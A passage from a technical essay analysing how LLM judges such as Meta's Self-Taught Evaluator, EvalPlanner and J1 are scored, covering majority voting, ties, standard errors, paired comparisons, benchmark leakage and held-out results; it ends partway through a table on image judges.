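Average accuracy on single judgments therefore doesn't predict what voting will do. Consider three judges that are each right 75% of the time. The first has a 75% chance of being right on every pair, so voting takes it toward 100%. The second is always right on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, so it stays at 75%. The third is always right on 60% of the pairs and has a 37.5% chance of being right on the rest, so it falls toward 60%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five curves of accuracy against number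 of votes that all start at 75%, including one that dips before it rises. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that a mixture of easy and hard questions can also make accuracy rise and then fall.

A small average gain can hide losses on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised a Qwen model's average accuracy on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of them. A Llama model's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the problems. These were small models answering questions, not judging answers, and the problems were hard enough that a single answer was often more likely to be wrong than right. Voting should do less harm to a judge that is right on most pairs.

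Voting doesn't remove a preference for one position either. Suppose that on some pair the judge is right with probability p = 0.7 when the better answer is second and p = 0.4 when it is first. After 31 votes it is right 99% of the time in one order and 13% in the other, so voting makes the verdicts for the two orders disagree more often. Splitting 32 votes evenly between the orders would give the right verdict about 72% of the time, compared with an average of 56% when all the votes use one order. But Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1's both-order accuracy rises with more votes, so at least some of its verdict changes between orders come from noise that voting can remove.

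### What 32 votes added

The Self-Taught Evaluator gained 0.4 points from 32 votes, less than the 0.6-point spread between the five random orders. Almost all of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 81.0 to 82.5, while Chat Hard fell by 0.2 and Safety stayed the same. That pattern is plausible, since longer reasoning has more chances for the kind of mistake that voting removes, but one section of one test isn't much evidence.

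Wang and colleagues attribute the majority-vote score of 88.7 to the third round of training in their text, but list it under the fifth in their table. If the text were right, voting would have added 1.2 points to the third-round judge's score of 87.5. The table is probably right, because the judge scored 84.0 on Chat Hard with voting, close to the fifth-round judge's 84.2 and far from the third-round judge's 79.1.

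For J1-Llama-70B, 32 votes raised the PPE score from 69.6 to 70.4, with similar gains on human votes and on Correctness. The 8B version gained 1.5 points. The 70B model's largest gain on any part of PPE was 2.1 points, on mathematics.

Current judges also gain little from majority voting. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, compares 11 judge configurations on 402 yes-or-no criteria that people had also labeled. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy over the average single run by at most 0.42 percentage points, and with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort it lowered accuracy from 79.35% to 79.10%. That judge reached the same decision in all three runs on 95.3% of the criteria, so voting could only affect the other 4.7%. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found voting more useful on a similar task,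 but with diminishing returns.

Greedy decoding helps explain why the gains for the Meta judges are so small. If a judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, greedy decoding would always produce the more likely verdict, as would a majority vote over unlimited samples. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a model's chance of being right varies evenly between one third and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. The model averages 67% when sampled and 75% with greedy decoding. When a judge reasons first, greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning and can end at the less common verdict. Still, the single judgments in these papers probably already had part of the benefit of voting. In the invented example, a greedy judge might start much closer to 88.8 than to 85.0.

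### Why averaging helps pointwise judges more

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1, which scores each answer separately from 0 to 10. Response order therefore can't affect its scores, but it often gives both answers the same score and so doesn't pick a better one.

They dealt with this by sampling 32 scores for each answer and comparing the averages:

| Pointwise J1-Llama-70B | Human votes | Correctness | PPE average |
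|---|---|---|---|
| One score, greedy decoding | 50.6 | 65.0 | 57.8 |
| One score, sampled | 50.8 | 64.9 | 57.9 |
| Average of 32 scores | 65.1 | 74.8 | 70.0 |

The gain of 12.2 points is 15 times the pairwise version's gain from voting. Suppose the judge usually gives one answer an 8 and sometimes a 9, and usually gives a slightly worse answer an 8 and sometimes a 7. If it scores each answer once, they will often tie at 8. Over 32 samples, the averages might be 8.2 and 7.9, which reveals a preference that the ties hid.

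Ties account for most of the improvement on Correctness. With single scores, the judge tied on 13.7% of these pairs, and Whitehouse and colleagues count a tie as a failure. Breaking those ties at random would raise the score from 65.0 to about 71.9. Averaging raised it to 74.8, so roughly 7 of the 9.8 points come from breaking ties and 3 from better judgment. The paper doesn't give a tie rate for the human votes, but ties could also explain why the judge scored only 50.6 there. It probably wasn't guessing, though the score is close to chance.

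After averaging, the pointwise J1 matches the pairwise J1, which scored 69.6 with one greedy judgment. However, it uses around 22,000 tokens per pair of answers instead of 500, because it needs 64 scores and Whitehouse and colleagues report 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning for each score.

### Giving the baseline the same budget

At 500 tokens per judgment, one pass over RewardBench takes about 1.5 million tokens, and 32 votes on each item take 48 million. A developer ranking a few models might accept the extra computation, but one who needs a reward for every answer during training probably won't. The single-judgment score is usually the relevant one, and a voting score is comparable only with another voting score.

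None of the three Meta papers reports majority-vote results for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. This hardly matters on RewardBench, where voting adds 0.4 points to the Self-Taught Evaluator's score, but on MT-Bench it changes which judge ranks higher. With one judgment per pair in each response order, the Self-Taught Evaluator agrees with people 78.9% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4 at 79.1%. With 32 votes, its agreement rises to 79.5%, higher than GPT-4's without voting.

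The nearest thing to a GPT-4o vote comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Instead of sampling many verdicts, they read the probability GPT-4o gave to each possible verdict or score and calculated the average. For a judge that answers without reasoning, this gives the same result as an unlimited number of samples. They tested the August 2024 version on RewardBench:

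| How GPT-4o judged | Most likely output | Average over outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scored each answer alone, no reasoning | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Scored each answer alone, with reasoning | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Picked the better answer, no reasoning | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Picked the better answer, with reasoning | 88.4 | 88.6 |

Like J1, GPT-4o gained most from averaging when it scored answers one at a time. Before averaging, it had tied on 17% of the pairs, and Wang, Zhang and Choi gave half credit for each tie. The averages picked the right answer on 72% of those pairs, 22 points more than half credit. Across all pairs, that adds 3.7 points (17% of 22), nearly all of the 4.0-point gain. The gain for GPT-4o with reasoning is smaller, but this method averages over only one reasoning trace, so it may understate what 32 separate traces would add.

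GPT-4o scored 90.5 in the best setup, well above the 86.7 that Saha and colleagues and Whitehouse and colleagues list for it. If the comparison used 90.5, J1's lead would shrink from 6.5 points to 2.8, and the Self-Taught Evaluator would trail by 1.8 even with its 32 votes. Averaging explains only 0.8 points of the difference between the two GPT-4o scores, since GPT-4o scored 89.7 without it. The rest must come from the prompt, or perhaps from a different version of GPT-4o.

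Experiments with newer models show how misleading unequal budgets can be. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had three sizes of GPT-5.4 score the four answers to each RewardBench 2 question once and then eight times.

| Judge | One score per answer | Average of eight | Cost of eight, relative to one GPT-5.4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 5 times |
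| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 79.2 | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 71.4 | 0.4 times |

A paper could report that the smallest model, nano, practically matches the largest, GPT-5.4, if it averaged eight scores from nano but used only one from GPT-5.4. With eight scores each, nano is 10 points behind. Much of the gain from averaging again comes from having fewer ties, which Lail and Markham count as wrong. Averaging cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Most of the gain came with the first three scores. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because OpenAI charges for the prompt once.

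Nano's result is still useful to a developer with a fixed budget, since eight nano scores cost less than half as much as one GPT-5.4 score. A small open judge with 32 votes might also be cheaper than a single call to GPT-4. "Same budget" can mean the same number of judgments or the same cost, and researchers should specify which they mean. Using majority voting for both models can also change which one ranks higher. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a case in which the model that was less accurate on single calls overtook the other under voting.

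### How much of a score is luck

Even a judge with no randomness would get a different score on a different set of pairs. The standard error estimates the size of this luck. For a judge with accuracy a on n pairs, the formula is:

SE = √( a × (1 − a) / n )

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy should be within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which is the accuracy the judge would have on an unlimited supply of similar pairs.

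RewardBench needs one more step, because its score is the average of four section scores. The standard errors combine as squares:

SE of the average = ¼ × √( SE²(Chat) + SE²(Chat Hard) + SE²(Safety) + SE²(Reasoning) )

For the Self-Taught Evaluator, the section standard errors are 0.96, 1.71, 1.03 and 1.04 points, so the overall standard error is 0.61. Chat Hard supplies about half of the uncertainty, since it has few pairs and the judge's accuracy there is lower than on Chat. (This treats Reasoning as a single pool of pairs. Combining mathematics and code separately barely changes the result.)

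| Judge and test | Score | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, RewardBench | 88.3 | 2,985 | 0.6 | ±1.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B, RewardBench | 93.3 | 2,985 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |
| J1-Llama-70B, JudgeBench | 60.0 | 350 | 2.6 | ±5.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B, FollowBenchEval | 69.3 | 205 | 3.2 | ±6.3 |

FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge can check answers against several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required word. Its 205 pairs and JudgeBench's 350 are too few to distinguish judges whose scores differ by two or three points.

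The margins already include the noise from random response order, because each pair counts as right or wrong whatever the reason. Averaging accuracy over both orders, or over several single judgments, reduces that part of the noise. Sida Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging several judgments leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas a majority vote changes it.

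The formula also assumes that the pairs are unrelated, but RewardBench's 984 code pairs come from only 164 programming problems, each in six languages. A judge that misunderstands a problem in Python may well misunderstand it in Java. Miller found that the correct standard error on a mathematics test with the same questions in many languages was almost twice the naive one. On RewardBench, even if the judge's verdicts on all six versions of a problem always agreed, the overall standard error would rise only from about 0.6 to 0.7.

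Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, o3-mini judged all 42 of JudgeBench's coding pairs correctly, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would also get all 42 right about 5% of the time.

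### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the difference between two scores is to square both scores' standard errors, add them and take the square root. This overestimates the error when both judges were tested on the same pairs, because a test with many easy pairs raises both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. A paired test uses only the pairs on which one judge was right and the other was wrong.

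Take two invented judges on 350 pairs. Judge A gets 210 right (60%) and judge B gets 196 right (56%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 182 | 28 |
| A wrong | 14 | 126 |

Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the 4-point difference, which is no evidence of a real lead. The paired formula is:

SE of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

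Here b is the number of pairs that only judge A got right, 28, and c is the number that only the other judge got right, 14. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the lead is 4.0 points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.6. By an exact test, 42 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 14 about 4% of the time, which is modest evidence for judge A.

Suppose the judges disagree more, so that only A is right on 84 pairs and only B is right on 70. Their scores are still 60% and 56%, but the paired standard error is 3.5 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish these two cases using only the published scores, so a paper has to give these counts or, better, each judge's verdict on every pair.

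Without those verdicts, readers can use a rule of thumb from Sida Wang's measurements. Across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. He mostly studied models that answer questions, so the rule may fit judges less well.

| Lead on RewardBench | Size | 95% margin, treated as unrelated | 95% margin, rule of thumb |
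|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator over GPT-4 | 2.4 | ±1.8 | ±1.2 to 1.4 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator over GPT-4o | 1.6 | ±1.8 | ±1.2 to 1.3 |
| J1-Llama-70B over GPT-4o | 6.5 | ±1.7 | ±1.0 to 1.3 |

J1's lead is far too large to be luck in the choice of pairs. The Self-Taught Evaluator's lead over the January 2024 GPT-4 probably isn't luck either, but its lead over GPT-4o is borderline. The same rule requires a lead of about 5 points on JudgeBench, and J1's 60.0 is only 3.4 above the 56.6 that Tan and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

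These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of pairs and the randomness in the verdicts. They do not cover the choice of prompt or model version for GPT-4o, and changing either could be enough to turn the Self-Taught Evaluator's 1.6-point lead into a deficit.

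## Testing whether the gains hold on held-out benchmarks

J1-Llama-70B's lead over GPT-4o on RewardBench is far too large to be due to chance, but it could still be specific to that benchmark. If training made a judge better at evaluating answers in general, its scores should also rise on benchmarks that its developers didn't use while building it. The 70-billion-parameter versions of EvalPlanner and J1 mostly show such gains. The Self-Taught Evaluator's gains are less consistent, and a small version of EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but scored below its seed model on two other benchmarks.

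### What the developers used

Training produces many versions of a judge, and the developers have to pick one to publish. Wang and colleagues picked theirs by accuracy and position bias on their own held-out set. Saha and colleagues used 150 WildChat pairs and 150 MATH pairs that they had set aside, with each pair in both orders. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) every 100 steps for up to 1,000 steps, so each training stage had at most ten candidates, and they didn't use RewardBench to choose among them. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to publish by overall accuracy on RewardBench, so its score of 93.3 comes from the same test they used to select it.

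The bias from picking the top scorer is probably small. Suppose J1 was chosen from ten equally good candidates. If their scores were independent, the best would land about 1.5 standard errors above the average. J1's standard error on RewardBench is 0.5 points, so selection would add about 0.8 points. Real candidates share most of their mistakes, which makes the bias even smaller. Selection therefore can't account for much of J1's 7.9-point gain over its seed.

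Design choices are harder to rule out as a source of overfitting. Saha and colleagues ran all their ablations on RewardBench. In one of them, free-form evaluation plans scored 86.8, against 83.9 for plans written as lists of criteria and 84.8 for verification questions. If results like these guided the design, the method itself is tuned to RewardBench to some degree, whichever pairs the developers used to pick the checkpoint.

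RewardBench doesn't separate similar judges very well. Whitehouse and colleagues report results for eight versions of the 8-billion-parameter J1, with different rewards, prompts and training settings. The eight scores span only 1.7 points on RewardBench, but 5.5 on JudgeBench and 9.2 on FollowBenchEval. Some of that wider spread is noise, because the other two tests are small.

A test can also share material with the training data without sharing any pairs. EvalPlanner and J1 trained on problems from MATH, so a subset built from MATH is only partly held out for them, even if no problem appears in both. Such reuse is common. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the main benchmarks for reward models and marks RewardBench, RM-Bench and the Correctness half of PPE as relying on prompts from existing datasets.

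### Leaked test questions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained scalar reward models on about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets, and the largest model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Some of the training prompts turned out to overlap with RewardBench's prompts. When the developers removed those pairs and retrained the models, the RewardBench scores rose.

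Scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses new prompts, support the same conclusion. Malik and colleagues report 75.8 for the original 27-billion-parameter model and 75.3 for the retrained version. If the overlap had inflated the original model's RewardBench score, retraining on the cleaned data should have lowered it.

The likely reason is that a leaked prompt helps a judge very little. About 73% of the Skywork pairs come from Magpie, a collection in which a language model wrote the prompts and answers, and another reward model chose the better answer. Training on such a pair may expose a judge to a test question, but not to the test's two answers or the label showing which is right. A leak of complete test pairs with their labels would be far more serious.

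Magpie also shows how test questions can get into synthetic data without anyone copying them. It gave a chat model only the opening of a conversation and let the model write the user's question. A model that has memorized benchmark questions might write those. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), this is no longer a remote possibility. The paper tested four public base models (models without chat training) by giving each a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing past its answer. Some models wrote out more questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers, and in one case repeated a typo from the original.

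The researchers counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Several of the test sets they checked also supply questions to benchmarks for judges:

| Test set | Where judges meet it | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | RewardBench (code) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
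| GPQA | PPE Correctness | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP+ | PPE Correctness | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | PPE Correctness | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | PPE Correctness (MATH) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that has memorized the working programs in RewardBench's code pairs could find the bug in the other program by comparing the text, without following the logic. High scores on the code pairs are therefore weak evidence of reasoning for a judge built on a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash. A recitation rate of 0% doesn't prove that a test set is clean, since a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it.

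None of the four models is a seed of the three Meta judges, so these figures don't measure how much the Llama models had memorized. The safest response is to compare each judge with its own seed. The trained judge probably retains whatever its seed memorized, so most of the effect cancels out in the difference between them. It doesn't cancel out in a comparison with GPT-4o, which had different training data.

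### Scores before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on four benchmarks besides RewardBench. Three of them had already appeared in the EvalPlanner paper:

- RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style. It has easy, normal and hard parts, and in the hard part polished formatting can distract the judge from an error.
- FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge can check up to five constraints at once. Saha and colleagues made it themselves, from an existing benchmark called FollowBench. A small model wrote two answers to each prompt, one of which meets every constraint while the other breaks at least one.
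- JudgeBench consists of correct and incorrect answers by GPT-4o to hard questions.

The fourth is PPE. Its Correctness half splits by subject, so those results come later.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct** | 84.0 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator (later version) | 90.0 (+6.0) | 73.6 (+8.7) | 46.8 (+2.4) | 48.3 (−2.0) |
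| EvalPlanner | 93.9 (+9.9) | 80.0 (+15.1) | 56.6 (+12.2) | 50.9 (+0.6) |
| Skywork-Critic | 93.3 (+9.3) | 74.1 (+9.2) | 52.2 (+7.8) | 57.1 (+6.8) |
| **Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct** | 85.4 | 69.5 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner | 93.8 (+8.4) | 82.1 (+12.6) | 65.4 (+13.2) | 56.6 (+8.0) |
| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3 (+7.9) | 82.7 (+13.2) | 69.3 (+17.1) | 60.0 (+11.4) |

(The bold rows are seed models, and the numbers in parentheses are gains over the seed above.)

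The Self-Taught Evaluator in the table is the later version that Saha and colleagues tested, not the one with the headline score of 88.3. They don't name its seed model. It is most likely Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the gains in that row depend on this guess.

J1 has the best record. It improved on all three other tests, and by more than it did on RewardBench. Its developers used RewardBench to select it, but these results are strong evidence that it didn't merely learn that benchmark's quirks. EvalPlanner's gains also carry over well to the other tests when it is trained from Llama 3.3.

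The Self-Taught Evaluator gained 8.7 points on RM-Bench but only 2.4 on FollowBenchEval, which amounts to five pairs out of 205. On JudgeBench it got seven fewer pairs right than the model it was presumably trained from: it lost five in coding, four in mathematics and two in knowledge, and gained four in reasoning. Differences this small could be due to chance, so training brought no visible improvement on FollowBenchEval or JudgeBench. A developer who chose this judge for its RewardBench score and then used it to check hard mathematics or code would have gained nothing over that starting model.

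Judges with similarly high RewardBench scores can perform quite differently on other benchmarks. The overall RewardBench scores in the two EvalPlanner rows are 93.9 and 93.8, but the version trained from Llama 3.3 is ahead by 8.8 points on FollowBenchEval and 5.7 on JudgeBench. The seed model explains most of the FollowBenchEval gap, since Llama 3.3 was already 7.8 points ahead there before training, but it doesn't explain the JudgeBench gap, since Llama 3.3 started 1.7 points behind.

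Comparison with Skywork-Critic helps to show whether label-free training generalizes worse than other training. Skywork-Critic is a pairwise judge trained on about 80,000 pairs, and Skywork reports that it ranked first among generative judges on RewardBench in September 2024. It matches J1's score of 93.3 on RewardBench but trails J1 on all three other tests, by 2.9 to 17.1 points. The EvalPlanner trained from Llama 3.1 is a fairer comparison because Skywork-Critic was built on the same version. That EvalPlanner scores higher than Skywork-Critic on RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval, but 6.2 points lower on JudgeBench. These results show no sign that synthetic pairs made the judges unusually dependent on RewardBench.

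On RM-Bench, the gains are largest on the hard part, where style is most misleading. EvalPlanner improved on its Llama 3.3 seed by 19.5 points there, compared with 14.5 on the normal part and 3.6 on the easy part. The hard part was where the seed scored lowest and the trained judge scored highest. Training therefore seems to have made the judge less sensitive to formatting, which should be useful well beyond RM-Bench.

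All of these comparisons come from Meta, and Tianlu Wang, Xian Li and Jason Weston co-wrote all three papers. A single group is likely to apply consistent settings, but it also chose which benchmarks to report. Retests by outside groups would be stronger evidence, and anyone with the hardware can retest the Self-Taught Evaluator because Meta has released its weights.

### One score, two descriptions

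The two newer Meta papers describe different ways of scoring RM-Bench. Saha and colleagues say they required the right verdict in both orders on every benchmark except RewardBench, while Whitehouse and colleagues say they used a single random order for RM-Bench. Yet both papers report 69.5 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 82.1 for EvalPlanner.

The two rules would almost never give the same score to one decimal place for one model, let alone two. Most likely the later paper reuses the earlier scores, and one of the descriptions is wrong. The scores of the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct weakly suggest that the single order was used. Its 54.0 on RM-Bench is close to the roughly 54 it scored on PPE Correctness in one order. When it had to be right in both orders, it scored only 30.2 on PPE Correctness and 32.3 on JudgeBench. But RM-Bench might just be an easier test.

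The scoring rule matters when reading a score in isolation, because guessing gives 50% under one rule and 25% under the other. The gains are safer to interpret if the seed and the trained judge were scored the same way, as seems likely from the shared numbers.

### Better judgment or steadier verdicts

Both JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval give credit only for pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A judge can therefore raise its score on these tests by becoming more consistent, even if it is right no more often on a single reading. Whitehouse and colleagues published enough detail on the 8-billion-parameter models to separate the two effects:

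| Test and judge | Average of the two orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JudgeBench** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (seed) | 54.9 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 50.5 | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 57.3 | 42.0 | 27.5 |
| **PPE Correctness** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (seed) | 54.4 | 30.2 | 21.4 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 52.7 | 37.3 | 31.9 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 58.8 | 39.1 | 21.5 |

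(The last column follows by subtraction and may include a few unreadable verdicts.)

The small J1's reported gain on JudgeBench is 9.7 points, but its average accuracy rose by only 2.4. It gets more pairs right in both response orders, but also more pairs wrong in both. On PPE Correctness, the improvement looks more genuine, since average accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders didn't grow.

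EvalPlanner-8B is the clearest example in the three papers of gains that don't carry over to every benchmark. Training raised its RewardBench score from 69.5 to 83.0, and it also gained about 14 points on RM-Bench and 15 on FollowBenchEval, but its average accuracy fell on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. Its verdicts on PPE Correctness became more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose by 10.5 points, while the share it got right in both rose by only 7.1. These pairs have checkable answers, so a difference of taste can't explain the drop in accuracy.

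Consistency still has some value, because a developer who discards contradictory verdicts will discard fewer pairs, though more of the remaining verdicts may be wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter judges, the papers don't give the seed's accuracy in each order, so it's unclear how much of J1's 11.4-point gain on JudgeBench comes from steadier verdicts.

### How much comes from learning to reason at length

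Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a model that works as a control, although they present it as a competitor. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made it by fine-tuning Llama on 800,000 long reasoning traces from its much larger model R1, without training it specifically as a judge. It started from the same Llama model as J1, so its gains show what general reasoning training can do.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Gain from R1's traces | J1's gain |
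|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | +11.3 | +13.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | +5.4 | +7.2 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | +2.4 | +17.1 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | −2.6 | +11.4 |

On RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, general reasoning practice brought about as much as 75 to 85% of J1's gain. Large gains on those two tests are therefore not strong evidence for judge training in particular. On the other three, J1 gained far more than the control, and this is the better evidence that its training taught something specific to judging. (Part of the difference on FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench may again be consistency, which J1 practiced by training on both orders.)

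The comparison also suggests that J1 is efficient. It used about 22,000 synthetic pairs and no traces from a stronger model, yet it beat the control on every test.

### Comparing held-out scores with GPT-4o

Neither of the two newer Meta papers gives GPT-4o's score on RM-Bench or FollowBenchEval. JudgeBench is the best available test of whether the leads over GPT-4-class evaluators carry over to held-out benchmarks, because the JudgeBench paper tested GPT-4o directly. GPT-4o scored 50.9 with a plain prompt and 56.6 with a prompt that told it to answer the question first.

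The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3, below both figures. EvalPlanner trained from Llama 3.3 scored 56.6, the same as GPT-4o with its better prompt, and J1 scored 3.4 points higher. These gaps are all approximate, because the benchmark's scoring counts some ties in GPT-4o's favor, but GPT-4o also wrote the answers being judged, which probably lowers its score by more than the ties raise it.

So the 2024 claim to outperform GPT-4 doesn't extend to this test, at least not against GPT-4o. J1 is roughly on par with GPT-4o here, or somewhat behind it after a correction for authorship, which is a much weaker result than its lead on RewardBench. J1 compares better on PPE Correctness, where it scored 72.9 and GPT-4o would probably reach only 62 to 67 even with a good prompt.

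### Which subjects improved on PPE Correctness

PPE Correctness takes its questions from five existing tests, each with its own way of checking answers. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH has math problems, MBPP-Plus has short Python problems, and IFEval gives instructions and a program can check whether they were followed.

| Subset | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | EvalPlanner | J1-Llama-70B | J1's gain |
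|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | +12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 78.4 | 79.0 | +6.9 |
| MBPP-Plus | 59.6 | 62.2 | 66.0 | +6.4 |
| IFEval | 62.3 | 64.3 | 67.3 | +5.0 |
| GPQA | 61.2 | 64.4 | 65.9 | +4.7 |
| Average | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 | +7.2 |

J1 gained about twice as much on MATH as on any other subset, as one would expect from a judge trained on MATH problems. Without MATH, its average gain falls from 7.2 to about 5.8 points. That is still a solid improvement, and it covers science, code and instruction-following, for which J1's training data had no checked answers. EvalPlanner's gain falls from 4.5 to 3.5 points without MATH.

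Training a judge on MATH problems doesn't guarantee that it will judge mathematics better on other benchmarks. The small EvalPlanner was trained on MATH problems, but its accuracy on PPE's MATH subset fell from 62.9 to 59.0. On JudgeBench's mathematics pairs, the large EvalPlanner scored 14 points above its base model when trained from Llama 3.3, but almost 4 points below it when trained from Llama 3.1. There are only 56 such pairs, so that drop amounts to two verdicts.

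Code is the weakest area outside RewardBench. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, no Meta judge with published category scores beat its seed model. The Self-Taught Evaluator got five fewer right, EvalPlanner trained from Llama 3.3 got one fewer, and the version trained from Llama 3.1 got the same number. The best sign of progress on code is J1's 6.4-point gain on MBPP-Plus, but that brings it only to 66.0, which is not high when guessing gives 50.

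A single held-out benchmark can mislead as well. The Skywork reward model that led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 scores 54.7 on PPE Correctness, and its scores on MATH (46.2) and GPQA (44.7) are below chance. Almost half of the Magpie pairs it was trained on were about mathematics, so a lack of math training data can't be the reason. But on RewardBench 2, the same model ranks 12th of the 21 in the main table and scores 70.5 on mathematics. Either its weaknesses are very specific or something went wrong in the PPE run.

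### What RewardBench 2 could add

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to address the problem of reused prompts. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. They also compared the prompts with 20 common benchmarks and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

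| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers know which answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models have to agree on whether each answer is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules for each kind of request, then a manual check |
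| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to slightly altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote the questions and checked the answers |

The Ties domain instead uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains.

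Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Harder questions are one reason, but the change from choosing between two answers to choosing among four could alone produce a drop of that size. To choose the right answer out of four, a judge has to prefer it to each of the other three. If a judge is right in 90% of pairs and the three comparisons are independent, it would succeed 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

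Malik and colleagues also found signs that other developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. They trained their own reward models and found that scores on the two benchmarks tracked each other more closely for these models than for other developers' models. This is a good reason to discount small leads on the old leaderboard, though it isn't evidence against any particular judge.

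The main results table covers 21 models, but none of the three Meta judges. Scores range from 72.5 to 84.1, with the top score going to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5. Meta's judges compare two answers at a time, so a tester would first have to decide how to use them to pick one answer out of four, for example with a knockout tournament.

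Even this test would not be entirely neutral for the Meta judges. The new prompts come from the same project as WildChat, which supplied most of the judges' training prompts. More importantly, Focus is the largest domain, and its wrong answers are made in almost the same way as the bad answers in the judges' training pairs. Anyone who tests a judge of this type on RewardBench 2 should also report the average without Focus.

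### The same idea with images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* tests whether the approach works for answers about images. The researchers, most of them at Meta or the University of Washington, started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a small model that reads text and images. For open-ended questions, the model described an image and wrote a second version with deliberate errors, such as the wrong number of objects. For short-answer questions, the model answered each question 16 times. The researchers treated the most common answer as the better one and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse one.

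The rest largely follows the Self-Taught Evaluator's training loop, but with a stricter filter that keeps a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. The share of data that passed rose from 19% in the first round to 43% by the fourth.

According to the abstract, the judge improved from 0.38 to 0.51 on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of image tasks, and often outperforms much larger models, including GPT-4o. But the results table gives a final average of 0.538. The researchers also tested the judge on a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench.

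| Benchmark and category | Before training | After four rounds | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VL-RewardBench** | 38.3 | 53.8 | 62.4 |
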